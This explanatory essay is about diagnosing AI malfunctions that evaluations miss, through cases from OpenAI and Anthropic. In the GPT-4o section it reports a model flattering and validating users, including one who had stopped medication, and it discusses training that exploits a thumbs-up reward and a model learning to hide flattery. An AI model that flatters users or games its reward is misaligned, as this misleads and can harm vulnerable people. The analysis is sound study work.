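# Diagnosing malfunction in AI systems when tests pass but operators suspect a fault

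## What a malfunction is when the tests pass

Companies that build AI systems test each new version before release and keep measuring it afterwards. Sometimes every measurement is good, but someone who works with the system thinks it has got worse or is behaving oddly. This operator may be an engineer at the company, a tester, or a customer who uses the product all day. Some operators in this position have been right, some have been right that there was a problem but wrong about its cause, and some have been wrong altogether.

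Most of the systems discussed here are language models, programs that answer a written request by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training determines the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that stay the same from one request to the next until the company replaces them.

A malfunction is a departure of the whole delivered system from what its makers intend, or from what they led its users to expect. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a service as a system's behaviour as its users perceive it, and a failure as the event in which that service departs from correct service. Under this taxonomy, a service can fail because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The second case is important for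 language models because nobody has written a complete specification of a good conversation, and a model can do exactly what its training rewarded and still fail its users. The taxonomy also distinguishes a failure from a fault, its "adjudged or hypothesized cause", which an operator who sees a failure usually has to guess.

### What companies check before and after release

The basic test is the evaluation, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI gave a fairly full account of its evaluations and other checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), after withdrawing an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users. The company says it scores each candidate version on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treats the scores as a proxy for the model's usefulness. Separate safety evaluations concentrate on harm that a malicious user could do with the model's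 help, and a bad result can block a release. At the time, OpenAI used tests for invented facts and deception mostly to track progress over the years. For its most capable models, it also asks people inside and outside the company to attack the model and look for new risks, a practice called red teaming.

Two further checks rely on people who are not attacking the model. In expert testing, experienced staff use the model without a script and judge how it feels in practice; OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old, and the company compares the groups on aggregate measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses similar checks. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) mentions benchmarks (standard public or internal evaluations), safety evaluations, performance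 metrics and spot checks by engineers, followed by release to a small "canary" group to limit how many people a bad change reaches.

These checks fail in different ways. An evaluation measures only what its designers thought to test. An A/B test averages over users, so a fault that affects one user in a hundred barely changes the result, and a change that pleases people for a bad reason counts as an improvement. Expert testers can find problems that nobody had listed in advance, but they report impressions, and the people deciding on a release have no obvious way to weigh those against good scores. After release, the company can also count complaints, but there are always some, and Anthropic found it hard to tell early reports of a real decline in August 2025 from ordinary variation in user feedback.

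### What the operator may be sensing

The simplest possibility is a broken component. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that it struggled with basic tasks. Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained that the "autoswitcher", the software that sends each question to one model or another, had been down for part of a day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). A fault of this kind is in a specific part of the system, and engineers who find it can usually repair it.

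An AI system can malfunction without a broken part when training gives it an unwanted behaviour. The flattering version of GPT-4o ran as its engineers had built it, and the flattery came from its training, so looking for a bug in the servers would not have found the cause. The flattery was still a malfunction because OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage such behaviour.

Another possibility is a deliberate trade-off that users dislike. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, roughly the amount of computation a model spends before it answers, in its programming tool Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that some users had been waiting far too long for answers, and that internal testing had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks at the lower setting. Users soon said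 that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change in April. The tool had worked as Anthropic intended, but whether it had worked as users could expect is less clear and depends on what the company had told them about the product they were paying for.

Finally, there may have been no change at all. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer on Monday and a poor one on Tuesday. Turning off the randomness doesn't completely remove this variation. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) traces what remains to rounding. In a computer's arithmetic, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and these differences accumulate until the same model gives different answers depending on the hardware, the software and even the other requests the server handles in the same batch.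 The paper cites work on reasoning models in which accuracy moved by up to 9% under changes that in theory should have made no difference. A string of bad answers is therefore not enough to show that the system has changed, even if the answers really are bad.

These categories can overlap. OpenAI's Codex team, which makes a rival programming tool, spent part of October 2025 looking for the cause of a reported decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large cause and suggests a combination of shifts in behaviour and smaller concrete problems. Users tend to describe all of these in the same few words, so the wording of a complaint is a poor guide to its cause.

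### The weights and the service

Whether "the system" has changed depends on what the term includes. It may mean only the weights, but a user receives the weights in some numerical format, the servers and software that run them, a hidden set of instructions, and often a harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. GPT-5 also has more than one set of weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower one for harder problems, a router that chooses between them, and smaller versions that take over once a user reaches a usage limit. While the router was broken, a benchmark run on either main model alone would presumably have given the same result as the day before.

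So two people can disagree about whether "the model" has got worse and both be right. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, attributed the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 to three faults in the harness, which had caused real problems for users, and not to the models. Programmers who reached the same models directly, through Anthropic's interface for software (its API), were unaffected. A benchmark run through the API would have accurately shown nothing wrong with the models.

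The gap is wider still for open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights so that any company can sell access to them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, define what a customer buys as a "service object" with eight parts:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here v is the model version, p the provider, π the protocol software uses to access the model, W the length of text it accepts, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. In Li and colleagues' data from late 2025, 23 of 29 providers offered the DeepSeek-V3 and R1 models, and the offerings differed enough in speed, text length and error handling to change how an application performed. Li and colleagues did not test whether the answers were equally good. They work for a company that compares such providers, so the company has an interest in the differences.

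*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues that examined the answers from services offering Meta's Llama models and found that a third of those tested deviated from the published weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) points to controlled experiments in which the serving software changed a model's output while the weights and sampling settings stayed fixed. This is why a definition of malfunction should cover everything the user receives. Confirming that the weights are correct rules out only one group of causes.

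### Gray failure

Engineers of cloud computing ran into the same problem earlier and gave it a name. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, drew on incidents at Microsoft's cloud service Azure. A system is in gray failure when at least one of its users observes that it is unhealthy while the system's own monitor observes that it is healthy. ("Users" here includes other programs.) They sort the possibilities by what each side observes:

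| | Users observe no problem | Users observe a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports health** | No failure | Gray failure |
| **Monitor reports trouble** | Early warning, or a monitor's false positive | Open failure, which soon gets a repair |

In one of their examples, a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that a customer rents, loses its network connection because of a software bug. The monitor checks for a regular signal from the machine, but that signal travels through the physical computer on which the virtual machine runs and doesn't use the broken connection. The signal keeps arriving, so the monitor records the machine as healthy and starts no repair until the customer reports the problem. The check correctly tests whether the machine is running, but it doesn't test the network connection.

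Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, applied the idea to a personal assistant built on language models. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the assistant failed silently, while 4,286 automated software tests and 827 further checks kept passing through most of them. A person reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of the failures, for example by remarking that a digest looked shallow. Unlike the virtual machine, a language model can also turn a fault into a fluent report, which is harder for the user to notice than a dead network connection. In one incident, a logging bug fed error messages into a model that was supposed to summarise news and notes, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a well-known website for sharing models.

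The 70% figure comes from one system and one independent author, who also ran that system, and the collection includes only failures that the automated checks had missed. The figure gives some idea of how such failures are discovered, but it doesn't show how often an uneasy reader is right, because Wu did not count the times somebody felt uneasy and nothing was wrong.

The definition of gray failure has a related limit, which is that it assumes the user's observation is accurate. This is reasonable when the user is a program whose requests time out, but a person's impression that a model's prose is duller than last week is less definite. When a user is unhappy and the monitor shows no problem, there may be a gray failure, or the user may be unhappy with a system that has no fault.

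### Missed faults, false alarms and the value of a pass

Two errors are possible. A missed fault is a real malfunction that people judge to be absent, so it continues to affect users. A false alarm is a suspected malfunction that does not exist. It takes up engineers' time, may lead the company to withdraw a version that was better than the old one, and makes the next objection easier to ignore. Given the same evidence, a company that reacts to weaker suspicions will miss fewer faults and raise more false alarms.

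How much weight a suspicion deserves depends on three quantities: the base rate, meaning how often a fault is present before anyone has objected or run a test; the sensitivity of the operator or the test, meaning the share of real faults that each detects; and how often each objects to a healthy system. An invented example shows how they combine. Suppose that a product has a fault in 5% of weeks, and that an experienced tester objects in 60% of the faulty weeks and in 15% of the healthy ones. The probability of a fault, given an objection, is then

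(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 0.17

The tester is four times as likely to object in a faulty week as in a healthy one, but healthy weeks are so much more common that about five in six objections are wrong.

Now the company runs an evaluation and the product passes. Suppose this evaluation catches 30% of faults and wrongly fails 5% of healthy versions. A better one catches 95% of faults and also wrongly fails 5% of healthy versions. Over 10,000 imaginary weeks, the counts are as follows.

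| | Faulty weeks | Healthy weeks | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Tester objects | 300 | 1,425 | 17% |
| Tester objects, weaker evaluation passes | 210 | 1,354 | 13% |
| Tester objects, better evaluation passes | 15 | 1,354 | 1% |

Passing the weaker evaluation barely reduces the suspicion, because a faulty version passes it 70% of the time and a healthy one 95%. After the pass, a fault is still more than twice as probable as it was before the tester objected. The better evaluation comes close to settling the question. A failure on the weaker one is quite informative, though. Both an objection and a failed test would occur in 90 faulty weeks and about 71 healthy ones, which puts the probability of a fault at 56%.

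The base rate of faults matters as much. If faults were present in 20% of weeks following a large update, the same tester's objection would raise the probability of a fault to 50%, and a pass on the weaker evaluation would then lower it only to about 42%.

The arithmetic assumes that the tester and the evaluation make mistakes independently, which may not be true in practice. If staff tend to notice the faults that no evaluation covers, the figure of 30% is too generous for the fault in question. When OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, its release checks included no evaluation for flattery, and good scores in mathematics and coding were little evidence of whether the model had that fault.

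Sensitivity also depends on how people analyze the scores. Kübler and colleagues ran part of a small Llama model's calculations at lower numerical precision and found that its accuracy fell by 0.79% across several benchmarks. Comparing the two averages as though they came from separate samples of questions would have made the drop look like chance, because that method overstates the uncertainty, by a factor of about 2.2 under typical conditions. Both versions had answered the same questions, so Kübler and colleagues looked only at those that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the lower precision had done no harm, the original version should have been right on about half of these. It was right on so many more that chance would produce such a result fewer than twice in 100,000 trials. This comparison is much more sensitive, but only for the skills that those benchmarks cover.

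A passing test is evidence against a suspected fault only to the extent that the test can detect that fault. In the extreme case, a pass provides no evidence. Wu found that 67 of the assistant's checks had been running an empty line of code for months because of a misnamed field, and all had passed.

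## Unease about tone: GPT-4o's flattery and the GPT-5 models' goblins

In April 2025 some of OpenAI's own testers felt that a new version of GPT-4o was behaving oddly. The company released it anyway because its scores were good, and had to withdraw it within days. A year later OpenAI published the history of a more minor fault, its GPT-5 models' increasing use of the word "goblin". Both faults apparently came from reward signals, the scores used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely. The usual evaluations revealed neither fault.

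### Four days in April

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. The one that went wrong reached its first users on 24 April 2025 and the rest the next day. Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Users began to complain right away. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying examples. In one, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking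 their truth.

OpenAI watched the early feedback for two days and by Sunday had decided that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. Goldman (2025), a journalist at Fortune, quotes an instruction in the new prompt to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday 28 April the company began returning all users to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was quicker because it left the model's weights unchanged, but OpenAI later acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

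The version before the April update had a milder form of the same fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff called the April update HH and its predecessor, from late March, GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. OpenAI still went back to GG, because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. Warnings about the earlier updates had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received a run of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails were enthusiastic, so a count of complaints would have missed them.

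The rollback therefore removed only the latest increase in flattery. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Those cases extend beyond the few days of the April update, so they can't show how much harm that version did by itself.

### How the training went wrong

OpenAI makes an update by giving a partly finished model further training. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on examples of good answers written by people or other models. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals represent different aims, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the balance between them shapes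 the model's behaviour.

The April update combined several changes, including more recent data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably added to the flattery, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

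A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this in combination. Suppose that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the signal from user ratings scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's overall advantage is

0.5w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.3

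This is positive once w exceeds 0.375. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two engineers each propose a change that raises it by 0.1. Either change alone brings w to 0.3, where the honest answer still wins by 0.06, but both together bring it to 0.4, where the flattering answer wins by 0.02. This advantage is small, but reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and its changes may have interacted in more complicated ways.

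In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train language models, suspects that the flattery arose because OpenAI built a separate model to predict thumbs-up ratings and training exploited it too easily. In his view, reinforcement learning with several rewards favors whichever is easiest to raise. He also cites the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that flattery probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as with a thumbs-up button.

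The ratings may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible and fits what researchers already knew about flattery, but its account does not prove it, since it describes no experiment in which the company retrained the model without the new signal.

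### What each check showed

OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but none measured flattery. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations included questions about suicide and health, but they focused on malicious users, so a model could pass most of them and still harm a well-meaning user by agreeing with everything they said.

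The A/B test also looked good. Users preferred HH's answers, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users were also more likely to come back daily. This result was misleading, because OpenAI had partly trained the update on users' ratings and then partly judged it by them, so a model would do well on the test whether it had learned to flatter or had really improved. The test was also too short to capture how people's feelings about a flattering model might change. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the brief explanation that OpenAI published first, concedes that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

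That left the expert testers, and there are two accounts of what they found. In OpenAI's version, some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery during the hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a much more definite complaint. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, the usual technical term for this kind of flattery.

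Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never entered the formal record of the tests. Or OpenAI may have remembered the objection as vaguer than it was. The Times relied partly on anonymous sources and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, so neither account is conclusive. Which one is right matters for judging the decision, because engineers can work out what to test from a complaint about excessive validation but not from a feeling that something is off.

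### The decision to launch

OpenAI had to decide whether some testers' subjective objections were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update on the grounds that users who had tried the model liked it, and a week later it called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought the biggest miss of the episode was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the "vibe checks".

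There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision to release the new GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. Lambert estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before such a release, and the unease was almost the only warning among them. He writes that models often feel odd in this work, and that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. For example, many programmers still thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than the version before it, though he considers its problems minor. He also suggests that the new GPT-4o may have been a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, withholding it would have deprived users of a real improvement.

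Jessica (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, questions the testers' judgement. She accepts that experts may notice subtle shifts that a benchmark misses. But she doubts that their opinions about a model's personality stay stable over time or show how risky an update is, since people's sense of what is appropriate changes as they learn what these models can do. She also points out that the effects of a change in tone are harder to predict than those of giving out dangerous information, and that judging is easier in hindsight.

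OpenAI's account also omits how often testers had objected to earlier updates that turned out to be fine, so an outsider can't tell how much weight their objection deserved. Lambert quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's maxim that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right", but one famous failure can't show that this is usually true.

Even so, the good results should have reduced this particular suspicion very little, like a pass on the weaker evaluation in the invented example of the tester. OpenAI also had reasons to expect this fault before anyone tested the update. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the strange emails had arrived in March, and the company had just added a reward signal that tends to favour agreeable answers.

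OpenAI could also have delayed the launch to write or borrow a test. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the company should have had such tests, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) he also wondered what they would have shown. Comparing HH with GG would have measured only the increase in flattery, not the amount already in GG, but it would at least have tested what apparently worried the testers. OpenAI was mistaken to treat its measurements as though they covered tone, though trusting many measurements over an unexplained feeling was ordinary practice and may often be right.

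### OpenAI's promises and its later releases

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and its tendency to invent facts or deceive, as possible reasons to block a release. It said it would do this based on qualitative signals, even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised to add evaluations for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain versions early, and announce even subtle changes.

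The evaluation appeared with GPT-5 in August 2025. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, the kind of test in which sycophancy had made HH popular. The fast model produced 69% less sycophancy than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying ones.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. Adler told Goldman that a company trying to teach a model not to flatter may instead teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious". If the training score resembles the evaluation score, a model that learns to avoid only recognisable flattery will improve on both. Human testers matter more then as an independent check, though they may also miss subtle flattery.

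In October 2025 OpenAI also introduced new evaluation sets for sensitive conversations, including one for emotional reliance, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. In June 2026 it announced an update meant to make GPT-5.5 Instant "more fun to talk to". According to *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026), the release notes explained the change in conversational style. OpenAI had not announced the April 2025 changes in advance because it expected them to be subtle, so these release notes were closer to what it had promised. For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) that could block even internal use, but its stated context is harmful actions in cybersecurity rather than tone.

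These steps add measurements and announcements, but in none of them did testers' impressions stop a release whose scores were good, as the most unusual of the promises envisaged. Outsiders might not learn of such a case, since a company can delay a model without giving its reasons, and Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone to verify its corrections independently. GPT-5's release also shows that human judgement can favour a launch. The fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on a test for sexually exploitative content, but OpenAI's researchers read the offending answers and judged them low in severity, and the release went ahead with a promise of improvements.

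OpenAI was also still under commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, partly because OpenAI had tried to make it less validating. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, so OpenAI was again pursuing the kind of measure on which HH had done well.

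### Counting goblins

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A problem of tone had got through the revised process, and the company began looking for specific verbal habits behind the complaints. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers asked the investigators to count those words too. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%.

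The count showed that the researcher had noticed a real change, but not what caused it or whether it mattered. A 175% increase could mean that a word went from four answers in 100,000 to eleven. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming, and the investigation that found the cause came only months later, when staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

This time the analysts looked at where the word occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average response elsewhere, because

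(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that the word would have been spread more evenly if the model had merely picked up an internet trend. The concentration suggested that something about the Nerdy setting was responsible. The exact cause was unclear, because the setting's instructions asked for playful language and people who choose such a personality may already be fonder of fantasy. But a third of the mentions came from responses outside the setting, and the word had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI began to suspect the training.

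To test this, staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to compare how the reward signals had scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers containing neither word. This is better than comparing simple averages across tasks, because answers to some requests, such as one for a fairy tale, might mention goblins and earn high scores for unrelated reasons. The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

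A signal with no preference would favour the creature answers in about half the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were, so an outsider cannot calculate how easily chance would produce 76.2%. The creature answers may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case the signal was rewarding playfulness in general rather than goblins in particular. This makes little difference to the model's habits, since training makes the whole of a rewarded answer more likely, including its odd words.

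### How the habit spread

Goblins also appeared in answers to people who had never chosen Nerdy, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. To find out why, OpenAI tracked the two words through training, with and without those instructions, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. For instance, if mentions doubled from ten to twenty per thousand Nerdy answers, they might also double from one to two per ten thousand other answers. The model uses the same weights in both settings, so a habit it learns in one can appear in the other.

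The parallel rise fits this explanation, but something else in the training could have increased both rates. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and see whether the goblins disappeared. OpenAI describes no such experiment and says only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer from the Nerdy training.

Fine-tuning can then strengthen the habit. The Nerdy reward favours playful answers, some of which contain a goblin, so the model mentions goblins more often as training continues. OpenAI reuses some of the model's answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate them, including the goblins, even if the original reward is no longer in use. When investigators searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", as well as other creatures that had become verbal tics, including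 raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

GPT-5.5 gives some further evidence that the habit no longer depended on the setting. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers after OpenAI retired Nerdy, the source of two-thirds of them, in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it produced more goblins than GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but that came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause.

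Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction that forbade talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). This left the habit in the weights, much as the emergency instructions of April 2025 had left the flattery there, and some people still saw creatures in the model's replies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) quotes a user who ran the model through OpenClaw, a separate tool for automating tasks, and found that it kept calling software bugs gremlins.

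This was a mild malfunction, and some users enjoyed it. It also shows why a fault in a reward signal is so hard to see during training. Engineers follow the reward scores to check that training is going well, but answers that mentioned goblins scored higher on the Nerdy signal, so the scores improved as the fault got worse. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, thumbs-up ratings must have worked in much the same way in GPT-4o.

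### Why the goblins were easier to trace

The safety researcher's suspicion was about two words, and a computer can search millions of answers for a word. OpenAI could then break the counts down by personality and compare them across training runs. There was no word to search for when GPT-4o's testers felt that the model was "slightly off". OpenAI also investigated the goblins after release, when a wrong guess would waste some staff time, whereas acting on the testers' objection to GPT-4o would have delayed a launch.

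Vague impressions can still be worth investigating. The search for verbal tics in GPT-5.1 began because users found the model overfamiliar, which is about as vague as what the GPT-4o testers reported. Somebody at OpenAI then asked which words and phrases might be giving that impression. OpenAI could have taken the same step with GPT-4o in April 2025, and if the Times account is right, the Model Behavior team already had, identifying excessive validation and eagerness to prolong the conversation. A word count can't measure these traits, but by August OpenAI was scoring flattery in realistic conversations.

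Counting also had limits. In November, a count confirmed the researcher's suspicion but led to no repair, because nobody had decided in advance how many goblins would be too many. In both stories the suspicion proved right, and OpenAI has not published a list of the investigations that led nowhere. The goblin report includes one small example, the word "frog", which the investigators also checked and found was mostly used legitimately.

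## Claude in August and September 2025: three server faults the evaluations missed

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of a decline in quality. The cause was faults in the servers and software that ran the models, which Anthropic's evaluations did not reveal. GPT-4o's flattery and the GPT-5 models' goblins, by contrast, came from training, so they were in the models' weights.

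Developers were posting examples of broken code and contradictory answers on Reddit, X and YouTube by late August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic opened an investigation around then, and on 17 September it published a postmortem that traced the decline in quality to three separate faults. This was gray failure in Huang and colleagues' sense, since users observed a problem that the company's own checks did not detect.

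### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Anthropic was preparing to offer Claude Sonnet 4 with a window of a million tokens and had set up some servers for this. From 5 August, a routing error sent some ordinary short requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. According to Anthropic, the error initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4.

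On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads incoming requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on 18 September.

Anthropic does not explain why servers set up for long texts handled short ones badly. An outside reader of the postmortem guessed on Hacker News that these servers saved memory, perhaps by compressing the model's stored record of the conversation or letting the model attend to only part of the text. Either technique could lower quality.

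### Corrupted output

The other two faults affected how the software picks each token. For every position in an answer, the model calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to the point where their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

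Suppose the model has written "17 + 25 =" and gives a probability of 0.970 to "42", 0.012 to "43" and 0.009 to "41", with the remaining 0.009 spread over thousands of other tokens. At a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps these three, which total 0.991, discards the rest, and then nearly always picks "42".

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimization meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very rare. In the example, a Thai word might have ranked beside "42", and top-p sampling would have kept it. Some users who asked a question in English saw a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. The same fault could put obvious syntax errors into code.

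Anthropic noticed this fairly quickly in its most capable models. On 29 August it told users that Claude Opus 4.1 had given some degraded answers between 25 and 28 August (notice reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic*, 2025). It blamed a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs the models, and said it had reversed the rollout for Opus 4.1 and was doing so for Opus 4. The models and dates match those given in the postmortem for the corrupted output. Sonnet 4 had this fault too, but Anthropic did not reverse the change for that model until 2 September.

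### The missing token

The most obscure fault sometimes removed the most probable token from the list. If "42" is removed in the example, the software picks "43" or "41", and the answer is wrong even though the model gave "42" a probability of 97%. In ordinary prose the second most probable word is often acceptable, so a reader may not notice the fault.

Anthropic had first seen the most probable token go missing in December 2024. Its explanation involves mixed precision, meaning that some steps of a calculation use more precise numbers than others. Anthropic's software calculated the probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The TPU's processor works natively in a more precise 32-bit format, so the compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to 32 bits to save time.

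As a simplified example of how a token can get lost this way, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.401. One step, working in 32 bits, records 0.401 as the highest probability. Another step stores the same probability in 16 bits, which rounds it to about 0.4004. If the software then keeps only tokens whose probability reaches the recorded maximum, it discards the most probable one.

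The engineers had seen the problem at temperature zero, where the software should always pick the most probable token, and had added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mismatch in precision and rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch. They deployed the rewrite on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

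The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler. A Claude model is spread over tens of chips or more, so ranking all the probabilities exactly takes a lot of coordination between them. Anthropic had been using a faster operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens but may make small errors among the least probable. The compiler fault sometimes made this operation return completely wrong results. The engineers had correctly explained the mismatch in precision, but the compiler fault could produce the same symptom, and it was exposed when they removed the workaround.

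This fault was also erratic. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It could come and go depending on which operations ran before or after it, or on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt might fail once and work the next time, so getting a good answer when repeating a user's request did little to rule out the fault.

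### Why the reports conflicted

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it directly as well as through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The faults affected some of these services and some models more than others.

| | Wrong servers | Corrupted output | Missing token |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
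| **Start** | 5 August, much worse from 29 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| **End** | 4 to 18 September, depending on the platform | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |
| **Where** | Mostly Anthropic's own service | Anthropic's own service | Anthropic's own service |
| **Published share** | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | None | None |

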